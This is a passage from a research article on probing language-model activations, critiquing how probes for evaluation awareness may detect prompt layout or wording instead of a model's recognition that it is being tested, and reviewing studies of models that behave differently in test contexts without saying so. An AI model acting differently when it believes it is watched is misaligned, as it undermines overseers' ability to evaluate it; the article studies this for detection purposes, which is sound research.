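where Perf is the score on held-out examples and the brackets mean that the classifier receives both inputs side by side. The zeros in the second term only keep the input the same size.

In the earlier example of 1,000 evaluation and deployment prompts, a rule based on layout classifies all but 100 correctly. The table compares three imaginary models.

| What the activations record | Activations alone | Layout alone | Difference | Both | Gain |
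|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Test status, but only for the exceptions | 55% | 90% | −35 | 100% | +10 |
| Test status for every prompt | 100% | 90% | +10 | 100% | +10 |

In the second model, a probe on the activations alone gets the 100 exceptions right and guesses on the other 900, so it classifies about 550 correctly. The activations contain exactly the information that layout lacks, and conditional probing gives +10 points, whereas subtraction gives −35 and wrongly suggests that the activations are useless.

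Adding the probe to the layout rule can also improve the classifier without raising its accuracy. Suppose the probe is right on 90% of the prompts, as in the original example, but its mistakes are unrelated to layout. The probe and the layout rule then agree on 820 prompts and are right on 810 of them. They disagree on the other 180, where the combined classifier can only guess and gets 90 right. That makes 900 correct answers in total, so the accuracy is still 90%. But the AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.97, because the combined classifier gives confident scores to the 820 prompts and intermediate scores to the 180.

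It is therefore better to measure the gain with AUROC or, as Hewitt and colleagues do, in bits. The score in bits is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The score is 0 when the classifier is certain of the correct label and 1 when it gives that label a probability of 0.5. In the example, the score is 0.47 bits per prompt with layout alone and 0.26 with layout and activations combined, so the activations contribute 0.21 bits.

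Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a language model with an embedding layer and two further layers. When they simply subtracted the embedding baseline, the first of these further layers appeared to add 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second 0.16. When the classifier also received the embedding, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the word itself was harder to recover from the second layer. For sentiment, the method made almost no difference.

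Adding an activation with thousands of dimensions to a few baseline features can cause overfitting and lower the held-out score. An alternative is to add only the probe's output. When Subhnil and colleagues did this, the AUROC of their text baseline rose by 0.037 on the smaller model and 0.041 on the larger one, to about 0.815 and 0.813. These scores are barely higher than the probe's alone, so its output already contained nearly all the useful information in the text features, plus some that they lacked. The additional information could be about whether the answer is right, but it could also come from a cue that the eleven features don't measure, since a gain rules out only the confounds that the baseline includes.

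### How strong should the baseline be?

A stronger text baseline isn't always a better test. Since the network computes its activations from the text, a classifier with the full text and unlimited computing power would gain nothing from seeing the activations. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but the original is far more useful to a reader. They therefore measure *usable* information, which is what a specified family of classifiers, such as linear ones, can extract.

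A probe may score no higher than a strong text-only baseline even if it detects the intended concept. A large language model trained to recognise harmful requests from their text may do so by working out whether they are harmful, so a match with it is no sign that the probe relied on something superficial. A match with a classifier that uses only counts of each word is more worrying, because those counts can't represent much more than vocabulary. Sentence embeddings fall in between, since the network that produces them may represent the concept itself. Reporting several baselines of increasing strength helps readers see where the probe's advantage disappears.

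In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether a model that had solved a competition problem would still succeed after someone reworded the problem or added a contradictory premise. They had few labelled cases, so they trained a linear probe on 497 other problems to predict difficulty, defined as the logarithm of the number of tokens a reference model needed. They then predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. Of 34 labelled cases, the probe was correct on 28, problem length on 24, and making the same guess every time for a given model on 18.

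The probe got 28 of 34 correct and length got 24, a paired difference of 12 percentage points with a 95% interval of 2 to 26, which excludes zero. The two scores would not differ significantly if treated as separate samples. The paper credits the improvement to the activations, but length is a weak baseline. The researchers also trained stronger text baselines to predict difficulty.

| Predictor | Correlation with difficulty on held-out problems | AUROC for robustness on 34 cases |
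|---|---|---|
| Twelve surface features | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| TF-IDF | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Probe | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.88 |

On the 34 cases, TF-IDF did almost as well as the probe, so these cases give little reason to think that activations are necessary. The researchers acknowledge that the cases cannot distinguish the probe from TF-IDF. On the 497 problems, the probe was clearly better than TF-IDF at predicting difficulty. The evidence that activations contain something beyond vocabulary is therefore about difficulty, not robustness, which was the property of interest.

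They also found that surface features explained about half of the variance in the probe's difficulty scores. This doesn't mean that half of the probe's accuracy came from surface features. The unexplained half of the variance probably contained some signal, because it ranked the 34 cases with an AUROC of 0.64 by itself. The explained half isn't necessarily a confound. The probe predicted longer reasoning for problems that asked for an "irreducible fraction", and such problems may take longer to solve. Whether a surface feature is a confound depends on whether it would still correlate with the concept in other data.

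### Comparing the probe with the model's own confidence

A baseline can also use the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies probes that predict how badly a language model will do at guessing the next token. Much of this can already be predicted from the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its top choice. Confidence isn't metadata, because computing it requires running the model, but anyone who can run a probe can usually get it too.

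Carmichael used a partial rank correlation, which converts the probe's output, the model's error and the control variables to ranks, regresses the first two on the controls and correlates the residuals. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the correlation between the probe's output and the error was 0.514 before any controls. Controlling for confidence reduced it to 0.289, and adding the size of the activation vector made no further difference. Adding the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, reduced it to 0.211.

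The fall from 0.514 to 0.289 is a loss of 44%. Across 14 models, the loss ranged from 44% to 76% and averaged 60%. The remainder was still somewhat useful. A probe trained on Wikipedia text, applied to question answering and allowed to flag 20% of cases, caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed.

Confidence is the right baseline for building a monitor, since a probe that only duplicates it isn't worth running. It is less suitable for deciding what the model represents, because a model might represent that its guess is unreliable and lower its confidence as a result. Controlling for confidence would then remove part of the representation under study, just as regressing out response length can remove a real difference in reasoning.

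### Embedding layers and untrained networks

Other baselines use parts of the network but skip most of its trained computation. The embedding layer is a table that gives each token a fixed vector, before the network combines tokens. If a probe on the embeddings predicts the label, the choice of words is enough to explain the score.

This check is weak when the probe reads only the last token, because the embedding represents that token alone. If every prompt ends with the same words, as in the experiment on three kinds of reasoning, a probe on the embeddings must score at chance, even if the classes use very different vocabulary. A high score in a later layer may then look like evidence that the network has computed the concept, although attention may only have carried information about vocabulary to the last position.

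Averaging the embeddings of all n tokens is a much better check. For a linear probe with weights w, the score apart from the constant is

w · (1/n) Σᵢ e(tᵢ) = Σᵥ (cᵥ/n) (w · e(v))

where e(v) is the embedding of token v and cᵥ is the number of times it occurs. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of token frequencies, so the probe is a kind of word-count classifier.

A high score from a very early layer is more informative than a low one. Wang and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts reached more than 99% accuracy at the last layer, but they already reached 94% to 98% at the first layer after the embedding. The network had done very little processing by that point, so a simple cue was probably enough to produce the early scores.

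An untrained network has the same architecture as the probed model but random weights, so it combines tokens, but not in a way it has learned. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used this baseline with LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and a more detailed grammatical tag with 1,327 possible values. With all the labelled data, probes on the untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below those on the best trained network for parts of speech and 8 points below for the detailed tags. With 1% of the data, they scored below the probes on every trained network, and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag.

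Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough data could memorise which combinations of neighbouring words went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector, and probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones. Random weights evidently preserved the identity of nearby words well enough for a probe to learn tagging from it.

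The test data can also make an untrained network look better than it is. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge probing datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. In edge probing, a probe receives vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a grammatical or semantic label. Many test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. They calculated that memorising these items was enough to classify 98% of the test set in one part-of-speech dataset, but only 3% in a dataset on relations between nouns.

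The authors then removed the items that a probe could have memorised. With a one-hidden-layer probe on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, BERT's lead over an untrained copy at predicting parts of speech grew from about 14 percentage points to 35. The trained networks were also clearly ahead on most of the other datasets, but a few showed little difference. For example, with a linear probe on English web text, BERT scored 67% and its untrained copy 63% at predicting whether one word depended grammatically on another.

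These results answer the objection that probes do equally well on trained and untrained networks, but not a more general objection from Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*. Their "context-only hypothesis" is that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. In BERT, they found that a probe could identify a neighbouring word from the embedding layer only 6% to 12% of the time, but from the third layer it identified the next word 62% of the time. A probe could therefore learn a grammatical task from the neighbouring words, even if the network represented no grammar.

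Kunz and Kuhlmann argued that none of the baselines then in use could rule this out. Random word vectors and random labels test only how much a probe can memorise. Embeddings contain little information about neighbouring words, so the hypothesis predicts that later layers will beat them. Untrained networks contain that information, but a trained network may store it in a form that is easier to use, or store more of the words that matter for the task. A trained network could therefore beat an untrained one even if the hypothesis is true, including on datasets without memorisable items.

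Limiting the probe's training data has given conflicting results. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, less data favoured the trained networks. But Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with up to about 1,000 training examples, a probe predicted the type of grammatical relation between two words better from BERT's embedding layer than from its sixth layer. With more examples, the sixth layer gave better results. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that probes with little data rely on simple clues, such as the word "the", which are easiest to recognise in the embeddings. They conclude that probing results can support claims about how easy a task is to learn from a set of vectors, but not about whether those vectors contain linguistic structure.

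Their argument was about grammar, but it also applies to safety probes. A trained network probably represents multiple-choice layout in a more usable form than an untrained one, because layout helps it predict the next token. A probe for test awareness that detected only layout could therefore outscore probes trained on both an untrained network and the embedding layer. A baseline classifier that is given the layout directly would better test whether layout explains the probe's score.

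## Can a probe mistake the layout of a prompt for its purpose?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It is a useful case here because benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, while users mostly type free-form requests. A 2026 experiment showed that a probe trained on these two kinds of prompt can learn the layout. It is harder to establish whether models also represent a prompt's purpose.

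Two studies from 2025 concluded that language models represent whether they are being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 203 questions about whether it was being evaluated, each once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Their probe was the difference between the model's mean activations for the two answers. They tested it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled "testing" or "deployment". They also built probes from other sets of questions and chose the best of 80 layers for each probe.

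| Method | AUROC on the 400 prompts |
|---|---|
| Probe from questions about evaluation | 0.816 |
| Probe from true-or-false questions about facts | 0.795 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

The probe trained on factual questions separated the two classes of prompt almost as well as Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation probe, even though its training questions had nothing to do with evaluation. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the evaluation probe had learned "meaningful evaluation awareness features", which they based on its clearly beating length, special characters and a random direction. Both probes may have picked up the same other difference between the classes. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that their probe misclassified some users' maths problems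 as tests.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, after excluding the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend. They measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranked deployment prompts above tests counted as much as one that ranked them correctly. Larger models might also separate multiple-choice questions from user requests more cleanly, which would produce the same trend. GPT-OSS-20B's best score fell substantially when the researchers changed the layout around the prompt by replacing the default chat template with either of two alternatives.

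### Word counts on the same 400 prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how well a classifier could separate these 400 prompts without using activations. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, close to the figure Nguyen and colleagues had found. But a classifier using counts of 725 words scored 0.993 on held-out prompts, against an average of 0.515 with shuffled labels. The weak length baseline had therefore made the two classes seem more similar than they were.

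The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. Words such as "choice", "choices" and "would" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment.

Noël stresses that this result describes the dataset and not the models. Nor does it show that word counts work better than the probes, because the word-count classifier learned from the labels of this dataset and the probes came from other data. It does show that any direction correlated with layout or source will separate the two classes, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a model represents evaluation. (Noël also found that directions built from permuted labels can come close to published scores, or even exceed them, as the section on shuffled labels explains.)

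### Crossing context with layout

Nguyen and colleagues trained their evaluation probe on "yes" and "no" answers that followed the same questions, so it had little chance to learn layout. The confound was in its test data. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined what happens when the training data contain the confound too.

The study used a crossed design, a dataset in which every value of the concept occurs with every value of the confound. The concept was context (evaluation or deployment) and the confound was format (benchmark or free-form), which gave four groups of prompts:

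- For evaluation prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova took questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of academic knowledge, school science and maths.
- For free-form deployment prompts, she took users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or maths word problems.
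- For free-form evaluation prompts, she took the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

Devbunova first trained a standard probe on only the benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The user messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so she sampled them to match the benchmark questions' distribution of lengths. This left 1,076 prompts in each group. She then trained a second probe on 80% of the data from all four groups and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

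| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the prompt format almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in benchmark format raised the share it classified as evaluations from 0% to 94.5%, and results at other layers were nearly the same. Because lengths were matched, the probe is unlikely to have learned to rely on length.

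Benchmark questions also tend to be more formal than chat, so Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user messages in an academic tone without adding benchmark structure. The standard probe classified about 0% of the rewritten messages as evaluations, so formality alone was not the cue.

Devbunova also checked the rewrites for mistakes and found that some contained answers, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field. Before these answers were removed, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. Afterwards it classified 94% to 95% of them that way, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the effect of format. Benchmark prompts normally stop before the answer, so the leak probably made the rewrites less like benchmark questions at the last token, where the probe read the activations.

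### What would a reader take for a test?

The labels in this experiment record where a prompt came from, and someone who saw only the prompt might label it differently. A user's request rewritten as a question with four options looks like an exam question, so a model could reasonably treat it as a test. The standard probe's score of 94.5% is what we would expect if the probe detected only layout. We would also expect this score if the probe detected the model's judgement that it faced a test, provided that the model bases this judgement on layout.

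Models themselves may well use a prompt's layout as a cue to its purpose. The preliminary LessWrong post *rephrasing reduces eval awareness* reports that rewording questions from maths datasets reduced evaluation awareness. If a model uses wording or layout as one of its cues, a probe's sensitivity to it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of evaluation.

The conversational test items have the opposite problem. They come from *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from English listening exams for Chinese students. Each MuTual item has a dialogue and four possible replies, only one of which makes sense. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, without the replies. One dialogue begins "Ma'am, you forgot your phone." Few readers would guess that this line came from a test, so it is hard to count the standard probe's 0% as a failure. Devbunova describes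 these items as an approximation.

Yet the second probe classified 100% of them as evaluations. It may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, although Devbunova concludes that it "successfully learns the underlying concept". In a MuTual line, one person speaks to another in simple English, while a ShareGPT message usually asks a chatbot to do something. The MuTual lines are also shorter, since Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3's wording appears in all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. The test set came from the same four groups as the training set, so all these cues would have worked there too.

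A linear probe can do this. If the activations from each group form a tight cluster, and the centres of the four clusters don't lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two clusters from the other two. As a control, one could train a probe to separate benchmark questions and ordinary user messages from reformatted messages and conversational test items. This division corresponds to neither context nor format. If a probe learned it equally well, the high scores for context would not be evidence of a concept.

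When Devbunova tested both probes on new sources, neither classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. The study's labelling rule counts all prompts from such benchmarks as evaluations, so a probe that had learned context should have recognised at least some of them, unless the prompts looked like ordinary requests to the model. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the standard training data lead to a probe that follows format, but little evidence that training on all four groups fixes this.

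### Matched pairs

Another way to keep layout out of the training data is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in what they state about the context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 such pairs from Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt presented a task as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. The researchers used the difference of means as a probe in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

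At its best layer, the probe distinguished prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations in the WildChat dataset with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two datasets differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the probe is unlikely to reflect these differences because the training pairs matched in all three.

Matching the pairs stops the probe from learning layout in training, but its direction can still overlap with the model's representation of layout. That overlap can raise the score on a test set where layout and label go together. One of the study's results suggests that the direction doesn't have a stable meaning. When the researchers averaged over tokens in Nemotron-49B, the AUROC in the middle and later layers was about 0.3. The probe thus ranked the honesty benchmark as more deployment-like than real conversations,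 although it had the opposite orientation on the two benchmarks used to set the threshold. A direction that represented test status should not reverse between benchmarks.

Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with the models' responses to 1,000 MASK prompts. All the prompts came from one benchmark, so differences between benchmarks and chat could not help the probe. Another language model rated how strongly each response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it never exceeded the best result from random directions.

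These correlations are less damning than they look, because the judge gave a score of zero to at least 93.9% of each model's responses. If a share p of responses scores above zero, a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would have a rank correlation of about

√(3p(1 − p))

which is only 0.38 when p is 5%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in test-like contexts. After they had suppressed all detected mentions of evaluation in one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in those contexts. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

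### A model that marks the tests it recognises

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label that doesn't depend on a prompt's source or on what the model writes about the prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

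The researchers then varied the system prompt's description of the context and kept the questions the same. The table shows how often the model used the symbol.

| Statement in the system prompt | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about the context | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

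When the prompt did not state its context, the model marked nearly all the exam-style questions in MMLU but few of the harmful requests in HarmBench, although both are benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this difference to the structured answer formats of capability benchmarks, which the original model often mentioned in its reasoning. But layout alone did not determine whether the model used the symbol, because explicitly denying that the prompt was a test reduced the rate on MMLU to almost zero without changing the layout of the questions. The statement about deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

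Next, the researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using ten linear probes built on the original model. Four probes were differences between mean activations for statements about evaluation and statements about deployment, and one of these used 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues. The best of the ten was built from the original model's reasoning, labeled by whether it mentioned evaluation or test questions. The table gives their AUROCs just before the model began to reason.

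| Dataset | Probe from 16 pairs | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

Because the label varies within each dataset, a probe can't score well here just by recognising the dataset. The probe from 16 pairs was close to chance or below it everywhere except on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Because the template differed in this way even within one benchmark, Donnelly and colleagues give the BBH scores little weight. The best probe did well on WildChat, but its results on the other two datasets were compatible with chance.

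These failures don't prove that the original model has no representation of evaluation. The extra training may have changed the activations so that probes built on the original model no longer fitted them. The symbol is also a trained behaviour that may not match what the model represents. The comparison with Heidari and colleagues is imperfect too, because the two studies used different models. Still, similar statement pairs gave AUROCs above 0.7 when the classes came from different datasets and mostly near 0.5 when the label varied within one dataset. We would expect this pattern if differences between datasets had contributed to the higher scores.

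### How to build a crossed design

To separate purpose from layout, a researcher first has to decide what in the prompt makes it a test. If a student pastes an exam question into a chatbot without adding a word, and a benchmark presents the same text, the activations are identical and no probe can distinguish the two cases. A probe can detect the purpose only if the prompt contains some evidence of it, such as a statement about who will read the answer or a realistic description of the situation.

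The researcher then puts every question into all four combinations of purpose and layout. With 250 questions, this gives 1,000 prompts:

| | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 250 | 250 |
| Deployment | 250 | 250 |

Since each question occurs once in every cell, subject matter can't predict the label. A rule based on layout scores 50%, down from 90% in the earlier example. The difference of means improves too, because anything the multiple-choice layout adds to the activations now affects both averages equally and cancels out.

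All four versions of a question should be on the same side of the train/test split, because they are related examples. If a language model rewrites some of the prompts, it should rewrite the others too, so that its style doesn't become a new cue. A text-only baseline can show whether some other difference remains, although it will also pick up the wording that states the purpose.

Results should be reported for each cell separately. If Devbunova's four groups were equally large, the standard probe's overall accuracy would be

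(98.8 + 100 + 5.5 + 0)/4 ≈ 51%

This looks like guessing, but the separate figures show a probe that follows layout with great consistency.

Building such a dataset from existing prompts can waste most of them. The two smaller cells in the earlier example had only 50 prompts each, so making all four cells equal would mean discarding 800 of the 1,000 prompts. Writing new prompts avoids this loss, but the number of cells doubles with each further confound that has two values. Crossing purpose with layout, length and tone takes 16 cells, or 4,000 prompts at 250 per cell.

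Many user requests can't sensibly become multiple-choice questions, so Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 sort the user messages first and rewrite only those that suited a benchmark format. The probe's results therefore apply to a narrower range of requests than users make.

Stating the purpose explicitly makes it easier to fill the cells, but the statement can become a confound. If every evaluation prompt contains the same sentence about an evaluator, a probe may learn to detect that sentence. The solution is to use many different statements. Noël combined six descriptions of evaluation with six of deployment around identical tasks, and found that the choice of wording affected the results considerably.

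## Does the result survive templates the probe has not seen?

A probe that has learned the wording or layout of its training prompts should do worse when these change. A held-out template split checks for this by testing the probe only on templates that were not used in training. Some probes pass this test, and researchers have fixed others by training them on more varied prompts. But passing proves little if all the templates for one class contain the same cue.

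### How to hold out a template

The researcher labels each example with its template and divides the templates into groups. She trains a probe on all groups but one, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats this until she has tested a probe on every group.

Suppose a researcher puts 100 questions into each of ten templates, which gives 1,000 prompts. Each prompt also contains a sentence that states whether it is an evaluation. In each of five templates, 95 of the 100 prompts are evaluations, and in each of the other five, 95 are deployment prompts. The table shows the accuracy of a probe that ignores the sentence and detects only the template.

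| Split | What is new in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the combination of question and template | 95% |
| By question | The questions | 95% |
| By template | The templates | 50% on average |

In a random split, every template also occurs in training, so the probe can learn each template's most common label. Splitting by question keeps the ten versions of a question together, but it doesn't prevent this because each template still occurs in both the training and test sets. For a new template, the probe has no information about which label is most common. It gives all 100 prompts the same label and gets either 95 or 5 right, which averages 50%.

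Because an average can hide such extremes, the researcher should report the score for every template and point out the worst. In this example the worst score is 5%, while a probe that relied on the sentence would score 100% on every template. She can also calculate the AUROC within each template. The probe that relies on the template would score 0.5, even with a random split, because it gives every prompt in a template the same score.

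It is best to hold out templates in pairs, one evaluation-heavy and one deployment-heavy. Holding out a single evaluation-heavy template would leave four of that kind and five deployment-heavy ones for training. A probe with no better cue would then tend to predict "deployment" and get only 5% of the held-out examples right. The same problem would occur with each of the other templates, so the average accuracy would fall far below chance.

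The procedure also works for other kinds of model. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) applied it to a model that explains computer-generated proofs about systems. Each category of proof had four templates, and the researchers held out one at a time. The share of sound explanations fell from 90.0% to 82.4%, with drops of 3 to 11 percentage points across categories. The model had evidently learned more than its templates, but it still partly depended on them.

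Scores can vary much more when whole datasets are held out. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, holding out each of 29 datasets in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets, compared with 0.01 across ordinary random folds. The choice of held-out dataset mattered more than the type of probe. However, only seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes, so a badly placed cut-off may explain part of the spread. The same problem may also explain the low scores of Wang and colleagues' probes.

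### Deciding what belongs together

Splitting by question solves a different problem by keeping near-copies of training examples out of the test set. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a case from NQ-Swap, a dataset of paired prompts where only one prompt in each pair has a context that conflicts with what the model has learned. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, so the probe was tested on near-copies of training examples. Its accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, compared with 56% when the researchers kept pairs together. Leaks usually inflate scores, but this one lowered the score because the two prompts in a pair had opposite labels.

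Templates can also be nested, so holding out one level can leave another shared between training and test data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses sentences built from 340 combinations of a sentence frame with a profession, trait or activity. The researchers inserted contrasting words such as "man" and "woman" into each combination and kept all its sentences in the same fold. But the 340 combinations use at most 11 frames, so the same frame can occur in training with one profession and in testing with another. The overlap is harmless here because both words of a pair occur in every combination, so the frame can't predict the label. In a less balanced dataset, the researchers would have to hold out a frame with all 44 of its professions. As a further check, they had a language model paraphrase the templates.

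Translations are near-copies too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used short stories in Chinese and English, covering eight types of scenario. The researchers held out one type at a time and trained separate probes for each language, so that no probe was trained on a translation of its test stories.

### A new wording can reverse a probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form from layer 4 onwards. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes ranked almost every false statement above every true one.

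A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. A matching pair makes the statement true in the original template but false in the negated one, so no test on the original template could have distinguished this cue from truth.

In the middle layers, the probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along two directions, one that reverses with negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. A researcher who tested only one early layer could have seen the probe fail and wrongly concluded that the model lacks a more general representation of truth.

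### Cues that all the templates share

Suppose, in the example with ten templates, every evaluation-heavy template has four lettered options and no deployment-heavy template does. A probe that detects only the options will score 95% on every held-out template, as it does in a random split. New datasets won't solve this problem if they have the same layout, and more templates won't solve it if their author keeps the same habits. The researcher needs data in which the cue occurs with both labels, as in Devbunova's two-by-two dataset.

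*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect corrupted reasoning in five models. Keeping all variants of each problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, so the probes had not relied on remembering problems. Probes trained on four of the five types of error also detected the fifth, which makes it unlikely that they relied on a separate cue for each type. They could still have relied on something that all five types had in common, such as a step that is improbable given the text before it.

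### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

Difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness also depend on templates, because the researcher has to write some prompts that announce a test and others that suggest ordinary use. To measure how much this choice matters, Noël paired each of six descriptions of evaluation with each of six descriptions of deployment, and computed a direction from each of the 36 pairs by placing them around identical tasks. Noël then tested each direction on the 400 testing and deployment prompts from earlier studies, using the same score as those studies, which is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

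The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. Each pair contrasts the same evaluation, a trial monitored by an oversight team, with a different kind of deployment. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
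| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they described deployment as an agent's task, and the opposite if they described it as a private chat. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs, one of them only barely, and negative for 15.

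Extreme correlations are easy to get with four models. If the scores were normally distributed and had nothing to do with size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. The range Noël found is therefore about what 36 sets of scores unrelated to size would give.

To check whether the trends were just noise, Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and calculated each pair's trend on both. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, which rises to 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts in each half. So each pair of descriptions produces a stable trend across scoring prompts. However, both halves used the same four models. The trend may reflect how these four respond to a particular wording, and a fifth model might not show the same trend.

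The directions also varied with the wording. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Across ten models, the average cosine was 0.9995 for directions built from the same pair of descriptions but different tasks, and 0.3749 for directions built from different pairs of descriptions. The lower average corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees. It is still far above chance, since random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

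Even the average cosine of 0.3749 overstates the agreement between entirely different wordings, for which the expected cosine is only about 0.27. According to Noël's breakdown, 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation description and 31.5% to the deployment description. Of the 35 other pairs that each pair is compared with, five share its evaluation description, five share its deployment description and 25 share neither. The breakdown implies average cosines of about 0.67, 0.59 and 0.27 for these groups, which average 0.375 over all 35 comparisons.

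### Why more templates help and more items do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a method from behavioural research that estimates how much a measurement depends on how it is made. For the Qwen2.5 models, only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from stable differences between models. A much larger share arose because different templates (here, pairs of descriptions) favoured different models. The smallest model scored highest with 11 of the 36 templates, and the largest model with 14.

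The reliability of a comparison between models is

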